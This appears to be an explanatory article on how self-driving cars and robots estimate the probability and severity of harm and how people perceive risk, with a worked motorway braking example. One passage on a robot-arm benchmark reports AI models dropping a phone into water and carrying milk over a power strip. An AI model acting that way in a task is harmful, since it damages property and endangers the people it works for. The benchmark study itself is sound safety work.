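# How autonomous machines could estimate both the harm they may cause and how people perceive it

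## What the machine has to estimate, and why perceived risk counts

Self-driving cars, warehouse robots, care robots and delivery drones move among people and can injure them, so before each movement their software needs to estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. Researchers on automated driving and on robots that work near people have added a second estimate, of how dangerous the people involved think the situation is. Perceived danger often differs from actual danger, since a passenger can be terrified in a car that has ample room to stop or doze in one that doesn't. Radar can measure the distance to the vehicle ahead, but no sensor measures how safe a passenger thinks that distance is, so the machine has to infer it.

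### Harm, risk and perceived risk

Objective harm is injury, damage or other loss that occurs whatever anyone believes about it. If someone slips on an icy doorstep and breaks a wrist, the broken wrist is an objective harm. So is a dent in a parked car, even if the owner has not seen it. Subjective harm is harm as people experience it, meaning the danger they perceive and the distress this causes them. A neighbour who saw the fall and now dreads crossing the step every morning suffers subjective harm, though she has never slipped. Psychological harm is the fear, stress, shock or loss of trust that a machine's behaviour causes, and it can occur with or without a physical injury.

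Probability is how often a harm follows from a given kind of situation. If 2 in 100 people who cross the step slip, the probability of slipping is 2%. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened, so it is low for a bruise and high for a broken hip. Objective risk combines the two, and engineers estimate it from physical facts and data. He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) define what they call operational or actual risk the same way in *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*.

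The usual way to combine them is to multiply each possible outcome's probability by its severity and add up the results. The sum is the expected harm:

expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

where p stands for the probability of an outcome and s for its severity. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, gives a small worked case. An operation carries a 1% probability of an accident that kills five people and a 2% probability of a different accident that kills one. The expected harm is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths.

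According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), besides expected harm, "risk" can mean the unwanted event (lung cancer), its cause (smoking), its probability alone, or the fact that someone decides with known probabilities. The expected-harm sense entered risk analysis in 1975, with a study of nuclear reactor safety.

Perceived risk is how dangerous a person judges or feels a situation to be, and researchers usually record it as a rating, for instance from 0 to 10. In their driving simulator, He, Stapel and colleagues asked after each event, "How dangerous do you think was the previous event?" A visitor who mistakes the ice on the doorstep for wet stone might rate the danger 1, while the neighbour might rate it 9. The encyclopedia gives the example of the grass snake, which has no poison. A walker who does not know this is uncertain and may well be afraid, but she runs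 no risk of poisoning.

A machine needs a model of perceived risk separate from its own collision estimate, because people's appraisals of risk depend heavily on things that the standard measures leave out, such as whether they feel in control. Adding some error to the collision estimate would not account for these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that psychologists in the 1970s often treated perceived risk as a poor guess at objective risk, but later work found these other influences.

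That model also has to track how perceived risk changes over time. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected 141,628 ratings of short motorway videos from 2,164 people, who scored the most dangerous moment of each clip. They treated perceived risk as a hidden quantity that rises and falls during the event, and the ratings as partial evidence about it. Two clips can have the same peak even if one contains a short fright and the other a long stretch of unease.

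### Why model perceived risk at all?

There are three separate reasons to doubt that a machine has done its job if it keeps objective risk low, and that people will get used to the machine.

Fear and stress can themselves be harms. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, complain that safety research on these vehicles has mostly concerned physical safety. They adopt a wider standard from research on robots that work in contact with people, under which a robot's motion, appearance, gaze, speech and other features should cause no psychological discomfort or stress. Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, draw on medical ethics to argue that a robot meant to "do no harm" needs a catalogue of harms. Theirs includes emotional harm and injuries to dignity.

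"No discomfort" is a very strict standard, though. Hutler and colleagues do not count it as a harm when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps someone's toe, and by the same reasoning a half-second startle in a car probably should not count either. That reasoning does not cover a passenger who shakes for an hour afterwards. Drawing the line between these cases requires a severity scale for distress.

People also act on the danger they perceive. In the 2022 simulator experiment by He and colleagues, 25 participants supervised a car with Level 2 automation, which steers and keeps its distance but needs a driver to watch the road constantly. Other vehicles cut in and braked hard, and participants' use of the brake pedal was an effective indicator of high perceived risk and low trust. Over the longer term, drivers who perceive high risk because the automation behaves badly trust it less and may refuse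 to use it, as He, Happee and Wang (2023) note in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*.

These reactions can cause physical harm in turn. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, the computer scientist Scheutz imagines a cat sitting on a robot vacuum cleaner that starts up and frightens it, so that it jumps off and sprains an ankle. A driver frightened by what her car is doing might likewise brake needlessly and create a real emergency for the vehicle behind her. An estimate of collision probability that ignores her likely reaction is therefore wrong even as an estimate of objective risk.

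The last reason is that a worried person may have noticed something the sensors missed. A passenger can see that the driver in the next lane is looking at a phone, or may know that tractors leave mud on the road after the next bend. Level 2 automation is already designed to rely on a human supervisor to catch what the system misses. But this argument rests mostly on how such systems work, and the experimental evidence is largely inconclusive.

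Some of that evidence should make a designer cautious. In the 2022 experiment, most of the variation in perceived risk came from relative motion between the vehicles, which a car's radar already measures well. The remaining variation depended partly on the person. Experienced drivers were less sensitive to risk, and women reported more of it than men, though with only six women the comparison is weak. Ratings can also change for reasons unrelated to the road. In the experiment reported in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), people read different information about the risks of automated vehicles before they experienced one. Those who had read that the risk was low tended to give lower ratings afterwards, whether or not the vehicle made errors. However, simulator experiments are poorly suited to testing whether people know about hazards the machine can't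 detect, because no participant has local knowledge such as the mud round the bend. It seems safe to say only that a high rating sometimes reflects conditions on the road and sometimes reflects the person, and that the machine has to work out which.

Each of the three reasons can hold without the others. Fear can be a harm even if the person is mistaken and stays still. Her beliefs help predict what she will do as long as she acts on them, whether or not they are true. Only the argument about missing information needs her to be right some of the time. A designer could reject that argument and still have good grounds to model perceived risk. Accepting all three reasons still leaves open how much perceived risk should influence the machine's decisions.

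It also matters whose perception the machine estimates. The large video study by He and colleagues took the viewpoint of someone using the automated vehicle. A pedestrian at the kerb or a worker beside a robot can be just as frightened, and may react quite differently.

### Four combinations

If each estimate can be either low or high, there are four possible situations. The examples are invented.

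| | People perceive it as safe | People perceive it as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **It is safe** | A vehicle merges 80 m ahead on a dry, empty motorway and keeps its speed. | A robot arm swings quickly towards a worker, and a mechanical stop halts it half a metre away. |
| **It is dangerous** | A car takes a bridge at its normal speed. The surface looks wet but is ice. | A lorry's tyre bursts directly ahead in dense traffic. |

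Sirgabsou and colleagues worry about cases like the robot arm. They point out that people can see physically safe behaviour as a danger, or even a threat, when it is unusual and the machine does not communicate its intention well. An engineer who looks only at objective risk will miss this problem.

The icy bridge is worse because the driver sees no danger. He and colleagues (2023) warn that drivers may step in unnecessarily, but may also fail to recognise a danger that requires them to step in. With Level 2 automation the driver is the backup, so if she misses the danger, the car has no backup. A machine that tried only to keep its passengers calm would drive across the ice at full speed, because they would not be alarmed until it slid.

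Objective risk and perceived risk both vary by degrees, so someone has to decide how much objective risk still counts as "safe".

### "Objective" risk also rests on choices

Calling a risk "objective" involves other decisions too. Hansson (2010), in *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values*, argues that a statement about risk mixes facts with values, and that the task is to identify these ingredients and understand how they combine. He rejects both the view that physical facts alone determine risk and the view that risk is a social construction independent of physical facts.

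Part of estimating harm is deciding which outcomes count as harms. In his 2005 paper, Hansson observes that a tourist hoping for sun speaks of the "risk" of rain, while a farmer in a drought speaks of the "chance" of the same rain. Hutler and colleagues discuss a surgical robot that has to count a nicked artery as a harm but not an incision made as part of the operation, although the same cut would be an injury anywhere else. They also argue that how dangerous an object is depends on who is exposed to it and how vulnerable that person is. A floor-cleaning robot that would only annoy a young shopper by brushing past could seriously hurt an old man by knocking away his cane.

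A risk estimate also depends on which past cases count as comparable. Hansson says that to find the probability that an airbag fails to release, one should collect statistics from accidents involving that make of car. A new model has no such statistics, and the figures for earlier models can be used only if the design is essentially unchanged. Someone has to judge whether any changes are significant, because the accident figures alone cannot settle that. When the maker of an automated car rewrites its driving software, someone has to make the same judgement about every kilometre the car drove before the update.

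Even the expected-harm sum involves a choice about which risks to treat as equal. A 1 in 1,000 probability that 1,000 people die and a 1 in 10 probability that 10 people die both come to one expected death, so the sum treats them as equal. Hansson argues that there can be moral reasons to regard one as more serious than the other.

Once people agree on which harms to count, how to add them up and which cases are comparable, the data constrain the estimate of objective risk and someone else can check it. Two competent engineers who disagree about those choices can get different figures from the same crash records.

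### A worked example: a vehicle merges and brakes

A motorway case gives these quantities something definite to apply to. All of its values are assumed.

An automated car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with a person in the driver's seat. Another vehicle merges into the lane 10 m ahead at the same speed, then brakes at 5 m/s². The automated car begins to brake 0.3 seconds after the other vehicle does. Its maximum braking deceleration is uncertain, with a mean of 7 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s², so 6 or 8 m/s² would not be unusual.

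| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Speed of both vehicles at the merge | 25 m/s |
| Gap at the merge | 10 m |
| Braking of the vehicle ahead | 5 m/s² |
| Response time of the automated car | 0.3 s |
| Available braking of the automated car | mean 7 m/s², standard deviation 1 m/s² |

The numbers are close to situations that researchers have tested on people. In the 2022 simulator experiment by He and colleagues, the automation aimed for 100 km/h on an open road, and the formula for perceived risk derived from it applies to gaps under 33 m and to braking between 2 and 8 m/s² by the vehicle ahead. The 10 m gap is tight. At 25 m/s the car covers it in 0.4 seconds, a third of the 1.2-second gap that the simulator's automation tried to keep.

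The machine has to make an objective estimate of how likely the two vehicles are to collide and how badly anyone would be hurt if they did. It also has to make a subjective estimate of how dangerous the situation looks to the person in the driver's seat, who sees brake lights 10 m away and does not know what the car's brakes can do. Even the objective estimate depends on a choice of the kind Hansson describes. In a real car, the 7 and the 1 would come from records of earlier braking, and someone would have to decide whether to include braking on wet roads or with worn tyres.

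## Estimating how likely harm is

When a vehicle merges 10 m ahead of a self-driving car, the car's software has to estimate the probability of a crash by predicting where everything nearby may go over the next few seconds. It can't look up how often that exact situation has ended in a crash, because the same speeds, road surface and drivers have probably never come together before.

### From detections to a probability

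Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, describe a driving system that they tested in simulation, and they write the whole procedure as one equation. It starts with detection. The software draws a box around each thing that looks like a road user and gives it a probability of really being there, since a shadow can produce a box too. For each object it then predicts several future paths, with weights that add up to 1. Next it lays the car's own planned path over each of these futures and checks whether the two outlines ever overlap. The probability that the plan avoids one object is

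P(avoid) = (1 − e) + e × (total weight of the futures without an overlap)

where e is the probability that the object exists. The product of these values over all objects is the probability that the plan avoids everyone. One minus that product is the collision probability.

Suppose the camera detects a pedestrian at the kerb with e = 0.9. In the predicted futures, she waits (weight 0.7), walks along the pavement (0.2) or steps out in front of the car (0.1). The probability that the planned path avoids her is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91. If the probability of avoiding a cyclist further on is 0.98, multiplying the two gives 0.89, so the collision probability is about 11%.

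Prediction models learn the paths and weights from recorded traffic. The model in *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) uses a Waymo collection of more than 500,000 segments of city driving and predicts six possible futures for each road user. Six futures are enough to cover left turns, right turns and going straight at various speeds, but probably not a rare swerve that one driver in a thousand makes.

The weights, or the probabilities given to each path, are a weaker point than the paths themselves. *AeroCast* (2026), on predicting the flight of airborne obstacles such as drones, points out that most predictors of this type have their probabilities tested only indirectly. A common score measures the distance between the actual path and the closest predicted path, so a model can score well even if its weights are badly wrong. This matters because the collision probability is calculated directly from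 the weights.

A machine needs calibrated probabilities, which match observed frequencies. *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (2026) gives the standard definition, that about 80% of the predictions to which a model assigns 80% probability should come true. There is some evidence that calibration matters in practice. In tests on recorded scenes, *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) found that planners succeeded more often with better-calibrated predictions, while a smaller average position error did not necessarily help. However, the planners also took somewhat longer routes, and modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference.

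### Time to collision and time headway

Much simpler indicators are still widely used. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. *hia-gat* (2026) uses this formula to label risky moments on freeways. Time headway is the gap divided by the following vehicle's own speed. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that measures like time to collision take almost no computation and need no training data, but estimate risk from fixed assumptions about how the vehicles move.

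In the motorway example those assumptions fail badly. At the merge both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, so the closing speed is zero and the time to collision is undefined. When the automated car starts to brake 0.3 seconds after the other vehicle, the closing speed is 1.5 m/s, the gap is 9.8 m and the time to collision is 6.5 seconds. That seems safe compared with published danger thresholds, which are far lower. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) cites thresholds of 1.15 and 1.5 seconds, and stresses that they depend on the site and the study.

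If the car can brake at only 4.5 m/s², it will hit the vehicle ahead 4.2 seconds after that vehicle begins to brake. The time to collision doesn't drop below 1.5 seconds until the 2.9-second mark. An alarm at that threshold would be useless, because by then the car has already been braking as hard as it can for 2.6 seconds.

Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, measured how common this blind spot is, using 745,540 video frames of vehicles following one another on a Chinese expressway. In 51% of the frames, the follower was no faster than the leader, so time to collision was undefined. Laughter then calculated what would happen in every frame if the leader braked at 6 m/s² and the follower braked equally hard one second later. Among the frames classed as safe under a 1.5-second threshold, 14.3% would have ended in a collision. Leaders seldom brake that hard, so turning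 this figure into a probability of collision also requires an estimate of how often they do.

Time headway is a better indicator at the merge, where it is only 0.4 seconds. However, it ignores the difference in speed, so it would be just as short if the vehicle ahead were pulling away. Neither indicator accounts for how well the car can brake.

### Spreads of positions and sampled futures

A planner can instead describe another vehicle's position at each future moment by a probability distribution, often a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution) with a mean and a standard deviation. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, write the collision probability at one moment as

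P(collision) = ∫ₐ p(y) dy

where y is the other vehicle's position and heading relative to the car, p is its probability density, and the integral covers the set A of all positions and headings at which the two outlines overlap. Rectangles at arbitrary angles make this slow to compute. Tolksdorf and colleagues therefore cover each vehicle with several overlapping circles that stick out slightly at the edges, so that any error from the shape overestimates the probability.

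Cruder shapes give much worse estimates. *MoCCA* (Kern and Birkner, 2026) compares several for cars 5 m long and 2.2 m wide. A single circle around the whole car extends 1.63 m beyond each side, enough to make a close but harmless pass look like a crash. The paper's method slides a smaller circle along each car to the point nearest the other car. This is about 300 times as fast as checking 10,000 random samples, but the circle leaves part of the car uncovered, and in one test the method's error bound reached 49.6%. Kern and Birkner propose an extra safety distance to reduce this.

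A single bell curve also describes a choice poorly. If a driver approaching a fork may go left or right, the average of the two paths runs into the barrier between them. Mixtures of several curves avoid this. *DD-MDN* (2026), which predicts how people walk, fits such mixtures with a training score that penalises predictions that are misplaced or needlessly wide. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) draws regions meant to contain the vehicle a stated share of the time, say 95%. That share is an average over all cases, so the regions could contain nearly every vehicle in steady traffic and still miss many that cut in sharply.

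Sampling is the most flexible option because it works for any vehicle shape and any behaviour that the prediction model can generate. The software draws many complete futures at random and counts how many contain a collision. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) supplies a planner with futures sampled this way from a diffusion model, a type of neural network also used to generate images.

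Sampling takes computing time, and its estimates are noisy when collisions are rare. If the true probability is 1.4%, there is a 24% chance that 100 sampled futures contain no collision. With 10,000 samples, the estimate would typically be within about 0.1 percentage points of the truth. If a machine has little time for each decision, its designer may prefer a formula that is slightly wrong in a known direction.

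### The probability in the motorway example

The motorway example needs no sampling, because only the available braking is uncertain.

1. The vehicle ahead brakes from 25 m/s at 5 m/s² and stops after 25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 m.
2. The automated car covers 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 m before it begins to brake.
3. It therefore has 10 + 62.5 − 7.5 = 65 m in which to stop.
4. To stop in 65 m it needs a deceleration of at least 25² / (2 × 65) = 4.8 m/s².
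5. Available braking has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, so 4.8 lies about 2.2 standard deviations below the mean. A normal distribution has about 1.4% of its probability below that point.

The collision probability is thus about 1.4% if the vehicle ahead brakes in this way. Assuming that one merging vehicle in 1,000 does so, the collision probability per merge would be about 14 in a million.

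Suppose the car has measured the road surface and found good grip, so that available braking has a mean of 8 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold of 4.8 is now 6.4 standard deviations below the mean, and the calculated probability is around 1 in 10 billion. It is safe to call that risk negligible, but the number itself is unreliable because the bell curve doesn't account for a failed brake line or a patch of oil, which are surely more common than that.

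The road was the same in both calculations. With particular tyres on a particular surface, the car either can stop in 65 m or can't, and the 1.4% reflects how little information the car's software has. Both figures can be calibrated, the first across all merges on roads of unknown grip and the second across merges where the grip is known to be good. If both are, the risk on the remaining roads must be higher than 1.4%.

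The estimated probability of a crash also depends on how far ahead the software predicts. A prediction that ends after 4 seconds includes only the crashes that happen by then, which happen only if braking is below about 4.4 m/s². Their probability is 0.4%, less than a third of the total. Predictions further ahead tend to be less accurate, however. In the system built by Li and colleagues, even the predicted future closest to what happened was off by an average of 0.5 m over the first 2 seconds, and by 2 m at 4 seconds.

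### How the estimate goes wrong

In the equation from *CoSel*, a pedestrian whom no sensor reports contributes no factor to the product, so she has no effect on the result. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting pedestrians from the car's own sensor data in 72 simulated scenarios. The planner alone collided in 50 of them. The full system, which also receives detections from roadside sensors, collided in 19, compared with 17 when the car's own sensors worked. A second viewpoint therefore helps a great deal where one is available. The system's detectors also miss cones, barriers and debris, because the training data had no categories for them.

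In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) studied a simulated cruise control whose camera can fail to detect a vehicle ahead in rain or fog. They first learned from data which situations could produce a given camera reading, then made the car act on the most dangerous of these. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe, and journeys took 2.8% longer. It failed in the other 12, where the learned set of possible situations was not fully reliable. The method can guard against errors like those in its data, but new kinds of error remain a problem.

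Even when a car detects a person perfectly, that person may do something unexpected. A driver may signal left and go straight on, or a waiting pedestrian may step out. Li and colleagues supplement the learned predictions with a cautious assumption that anyone walking will continue at the same velocity. Their software rejects plans that cross the predicted path, so the car will sometimes brake for people who were about to stop at the kerb.

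People also react to the machine, and a fixed prediction of their movements leaves this out. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) used 683 simulated scenarios, in which the other road users moved as if the automated car did not exist. Real drivers might slow down to let the car in or close the gap to keep it out, and either response changes the probability of a collision.

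Multiplying probabilities is correct only if the errors are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose that in 2% of possible futures another car touches this one for a full second, and the software checks 100 times during that second. The true probability of contact is 2%, but treating the checks as independent gives 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes* (Weiss and Behl, 2025) reports this effect in 446 overtaking manoeuvres from a Formula One simulation. A method that assumed independence between time steps differed from the reference probability by 45 percentage points on average.

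Weiss and Behl's alternative converts the momentary collision probability P into a rate, λ = P / (1 − P), adds up that rate over the manoeuvre and calculates the total collision probability as 1 − exp(−∫λ dt). Checking more often then refines the sum without inflating it. The average error fell to 0.065. They chose this rate because it worked well on their racing data, so it would need to be tested separately on other traffic.

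The same assumption of independence underestimates the risk when applied to errors from different sensors. If two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 100 and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in 10,000. But if half of each detector's misses are the same people, such as those wearing dark clothing in heavy rain, both miss 1 pedestrian in 200.

All of these calculations concern collisions, but a machine can do harm without one. In the motorway example, the 1.4% leaves out the passenger thrown against the seat belt by hard braking, and the lorry behind that can't stop as quickly. The calculations leave out even more for robots that handle objects. Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, described hazards that arise when an object the robot is carrying interacts with something nearby, and argued that a robot's knowledge of such hazards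 will probably stay incomplete. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put general-purpose AI models in control of a robot arm. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The arm can do either without colliding with anything. To estimate the probability of these harms, the software needs to recognise the objects and know what liquid does to them.

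### Checking probabilities of rare events

A calibrated probability matches how often the event happens, which is easy to check when the event is common. Li and colleagues tested their collision predictor by sending cars along paths at constant speed on simulated maps it had not been trained on. Where the predicted collision risk was 35%, 24% of the paths ended in a collision, so the predictor overestimated the risk. This method can't check a prediction of one in a million, because there would be almost no collisions to count.

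The "rule of three" shows how much evidence a clean record provides. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a collision, the probability could still be as high as 1%.

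To show that the collision probability in the motorway example is below 1.4%, testers would need about 214 merges with hard braking and no crash. To show that it is below one in a million, they would need 3 million such merges. Only merges with hard braking count, so if one in 1,000 merges involves it, testers would need 3 billion merges in total.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that neither the system nor the conditions change. For example, three million merges on dry roads can't be used to estimate how likely harm is when merging on ice.

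A clean record also provides little evidence for distinguishing between small probabilities. Suppose one model estimates the probability of a collision at 1 in 100,000 per trial and another at 1 in 10,000. A run of 20,000 trials would have no collisions about 82% of the time if the first model is right, and about 14% of the time if the second is. Even though the models' estimates differ by a factor of ten, a test of that size may not show which is better.

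Simulation can run as many trials as the budget allows, but it misses whatever its assumptions leave out. A simulator that draws braking ability from the bell curve in the example will never produce a failed brake line. Another approach uses close calls, which are far more common than crashes. As Laughter describes, a large body of road-safety research fits a statistical curve to the most severe close calls observed and extrapolates from it to estimate how often crashes happen. The estimate depends on the curve keeping its shape beyond the data and on a consistent definition of a close call.

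That definition caused problems in the robot study by Zhu and colleagues. They propose a safety layer called LEASH and test it on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. They label a run as harmful if it causes damage or creates a situation that would probably have caused damage if nobody had intervened, so an arm about to hit a person gets the same label as one that strikes the table. In some task categories, a run also counts as harmful if the robot reaches for an object that is hazardous in that setting, even if it then stops, or carries something along a path that overlaps a protected object, even if nothing breaks.

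Zhu and colleagues deliberately merged actual and potential harm, because separating them would have meant judging how close each run came to damage, which they considered subjective and likely to produce inconsistent labels. This seems sensible for comparing robots, since two reviewers are more likely to agree. But the resulting harm rates, which ranged from 9% to 77% across six AI models without the safety layer, can't be read as probabilities of injury or damage, because the tasks are hazardous by design and a near miss counts as much as a broken phone. Converting them would require knowing what share of the near misses would have caused injury or damage, which the labels don't record.

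## Estimating how severe the harm would be, physical and psychological

The 1.4% collision probability in the motorway example includes both a tap on the bumper and a fatal crash. To distinguish between them, the car's software has to predict the speed of impact and how it would affect the people inside. Frights without a collision also vary in severity, but engineers have far less experience grading them.

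### Impact speed and injury

If the car can brake at only 4.5 m/s², it is still moving at √(25² − 2 × 4.5 × 65) = 6.3 m/s at the end of the 65 m in which it has to stop. At 4.0 m/s², it is still moving at 10.2 m/s. The car would hit a stationary object there at those speeds. But the vehicle ahead is still rolling when the car catches up with it, so the closing speed is only 3.5 m/s if the car brakes at 4.5 m/s², and 4.7 m/s if it brakes at 4.0 m/s².

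What injures the occupants is mainly the sudden change in their own vehicle's speed, known as delta-v (Δv). If the vehicles stay in contact after the impact,

Δv = closing speed × (mass of the other vehicle ÷ total mass of both)

so two cars of equal mass take half the closing speed each. A car that runs into a lorry ten times as heavy takes 91% of it.

Researchers fit curves to crash records to turn Δv into a probability of injury or death. Joksch (1993), in *Velocity Change and Fatality Risk in a Crash*, proposed a rule of thumb for the probability that a car driver dies. With Δv in metres per second it is

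P(death) = (Δv / 31.7)⁴

| Available braking | Closing speed at impact | Δv (equal masses) | Probability that a given driver dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 9 in a million |
| 4.0 m/s² | 4.7 m/s | 2.3 m/s | 29 in a million |
| None (brakes fail) | 10 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 620 in a million |

Risk rises with the fourth power of Δv, so doubling Δv makes the risk 16 times as high. If the vehicle ahead were the lorry, the risk in the top row would rise to nearly 100 in a million. These small figures are not very reliable, since hardly anyone dies in such gentle crashes and cars have become safer since 1993. They are good enough to show that a death is very unlikely and that the risk rises quickly as braking gets worse.

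A pedestrian is much worse off. Suppose that a driver has got out of a broken-down car and is standing at the end of those 65 m. She has almost no mass compared with the car, so she takes nearly the whole impact speed. Rosén and Sander (2009), in *Pedestrian Fatality Risk as a Function of Car Impact Speed*, fitted a curve to German accidents in which the front of a car hit an adult:

P(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.09v))

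where v is the impact speed in km/h. At 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) her probability of dying is about 0.8%, and at 10.2 m/s (37 km/h) it is 2.7%.

Curves for the risk of death leave out most low-speed injuries. Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor, such as a bruise) through 3 (serious) to 6 (currently untreatable). They fit a separate curve for the probability that a person's worst injury reaches each grade. The grades mostly reflect the threat to life, so a sprained neck stays at grade 1 even if it hurts for years.

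### Contact between people and robots

A robot arm in a factory moves more slowly than a car and may touch people many times a day, so robot engineers use limits on contact force and pressure instead of injury curves. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps a hand or other body part so that it can't move away, from transient contact, in which the robot only pushes the person. It also explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits for broad surfaces such as the arm itself.

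The limits became widely known through ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. It allows a force of 140 newtons on a clamped chest or hand and twice that for a push. Its pressure limits are based on when volunteers in tests said pressure began to hurt, so the limits are meant to keep contact below the level of injury.

An engineer can convert a force limit into a speed limit by treating the body part as a spring. The highest permissible speed is

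v = F / √(μk)

where F is the force limit, k the stiffness of the body part and μ the effective mass of the collision, which is 1 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂) for a robot part of mass m₁ and a body part of mass m₂. Take an arm with an effective moving mass of 12 kg. For a push against the chest, the specification assumes a body mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. That makes μ 9.2 kg and the speed limit 280 / √(9.2 × 25,000) = 0.58 m/s. A hand is stiffer but weighs only 0.6 kg and is easily knocked aside, so the same arm could strike it at up to 1.35 m/s.

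ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications. The contact limits are now in an "informative" annex, which gives guidance, and the main text has a clause on verifying biomechanical limits. ISO 10218-1, the companion standard for the robots themselves, also took over material from the specification, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. These standards cover only working adults in places that exclude or restrict the public, so a care robot that helps a frail 85-year-old out of bed would need its own limits.

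A contact limit also gives less information than an injury curve. A robot can use the limit to determine that 300 newtons is too much for a push on the chest, but not how much worse 600 would be. A planner needs that comparison to choose between two bad options.

Force limits don't protect against harms such as a robot spilling boiling water on someone. *Machine Understanding of Harms* (Jebari and Greenberg, 2026) proposes a way to work out what a machine has to track for such different kinds of harm. It starts with "thick" harm verbs like "puncture", "crush" and "poison", which describe how a harm happens and imply that it is bad. Human analysts, assisted by a large language model, break each verb down into the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions involved. "Poison", for instance, implies a substance, a way into the body and a dose that the body can't tolerate. A robot that tracks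 none of these can't recognise the danger of putting weedkiller next to the cooking oil. The method produces a specification for designers, who still have to find out how likely and how severe each harm is.

### Expected harm and the worst outcomes

To calculate expected harm, a designer needs a number for how bad each grade of injury is. The grade numbers can't be used for this, because a grade 4 injury is not twice as bad as a grade 2. For cost-benefit analysis, the US Department of Transportation counts a minor injury as 0.003 of a death, a serious one as 0.105 and a critical one (grade 5) as 0.593.

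Suppose every collision in the motorway example were like the one at 4.5 m/s², and assume that it gives each driver a 20% chance of a minor neck injury. The expected harm to one driver, for each merge in which the vehicle ahead brakes hard, is

0.014 × (0.2 × 0.003 + 0.000009 × 1) = 0.0000085

or 8.5 millionths of a death. Nearly all of it comes from sore necks. If one merge in 1,000 involves such braking, the figure per merge is 8.5 billionths.

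The available braking varies, and an average doesn't show that deaths are concentrated in the collisions where it is weakest. When Joksch's rule is applied across the whole bell curve, over a third of the expected deaths come from the roughly one-tenth of collisions in which the available braking is below 4.0 m/s².

Tail measures describe the worst outcomes separately from the rest. A common one, the conditional value at risk, is the average harm in the worst cases, for instance the worst 0.1%. Suppose a death counts as a harm of 1 and a minor injury as 0.003. A manoeuvre with a 1% chance of a minor injury then has the same expected harm, 0.00003, as one with a 3 in 100,000 chance of a death. In the worst 0.1% of cases, however, the average harm is 0.003 for the first manoeuvre and 0.03 for the second, which is ten times worse. If the cut-off is the worst 1% instead, the two come out equal.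 The designer has to choose the cut-off, and that choice can change how the manoeuvres rank.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) reviews decision rules that need no probabilities. Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This is close to useless on a road, because almost every manoeuvre could conceivably kill someone. Minimax regret looks at how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, and picks the option for which that largest possible gap is smallest.

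Another approach they discuss is probability weighting, which replaces each probability with a larger or smaller one to reflect how people respond to it. In their example, a maker of driverless cars has to choose between driving at the speed limit, with a one in a million chance of a fatal crash per trip, and driving at 80% of the limit, with half that chance. A quick, safe trip has a utility (a number for how good an outcome is) of 1, a slow, safe one 0.9, and a fatal crash −1,000,000. The expected utility is then about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, so the slower car is the better choice. But in the example most people still want the faster car after seeing the numbers. If the weighting treats both crash probabilities as zero, the faster car has the higher expected utility, 1 compared with 0.9.

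This explains the preference but is a poor reason to build the preference into a machine that will make millions of trips. People can also err in the other direction. Beckers and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who found that many Americans drove instead of flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and that more people died as a result.

### Harmful compared with what?

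The calculation above compares an injured driver with an uninjured one, which isn't always the right comparison. If a car stops hard enough to bruise a passenger's shoulder but saves her from a crash, she is better off than she would otherwise have been.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, therefore measure harm against what would have happened if the machine had taken some default action, such as doing nothing. The harm in a particular case is

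harm = max(0, U_default − U_actual)

where U is the person's utility. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the machine averages over the possibilities using a causal model, which describes how actions lead to outcomes.

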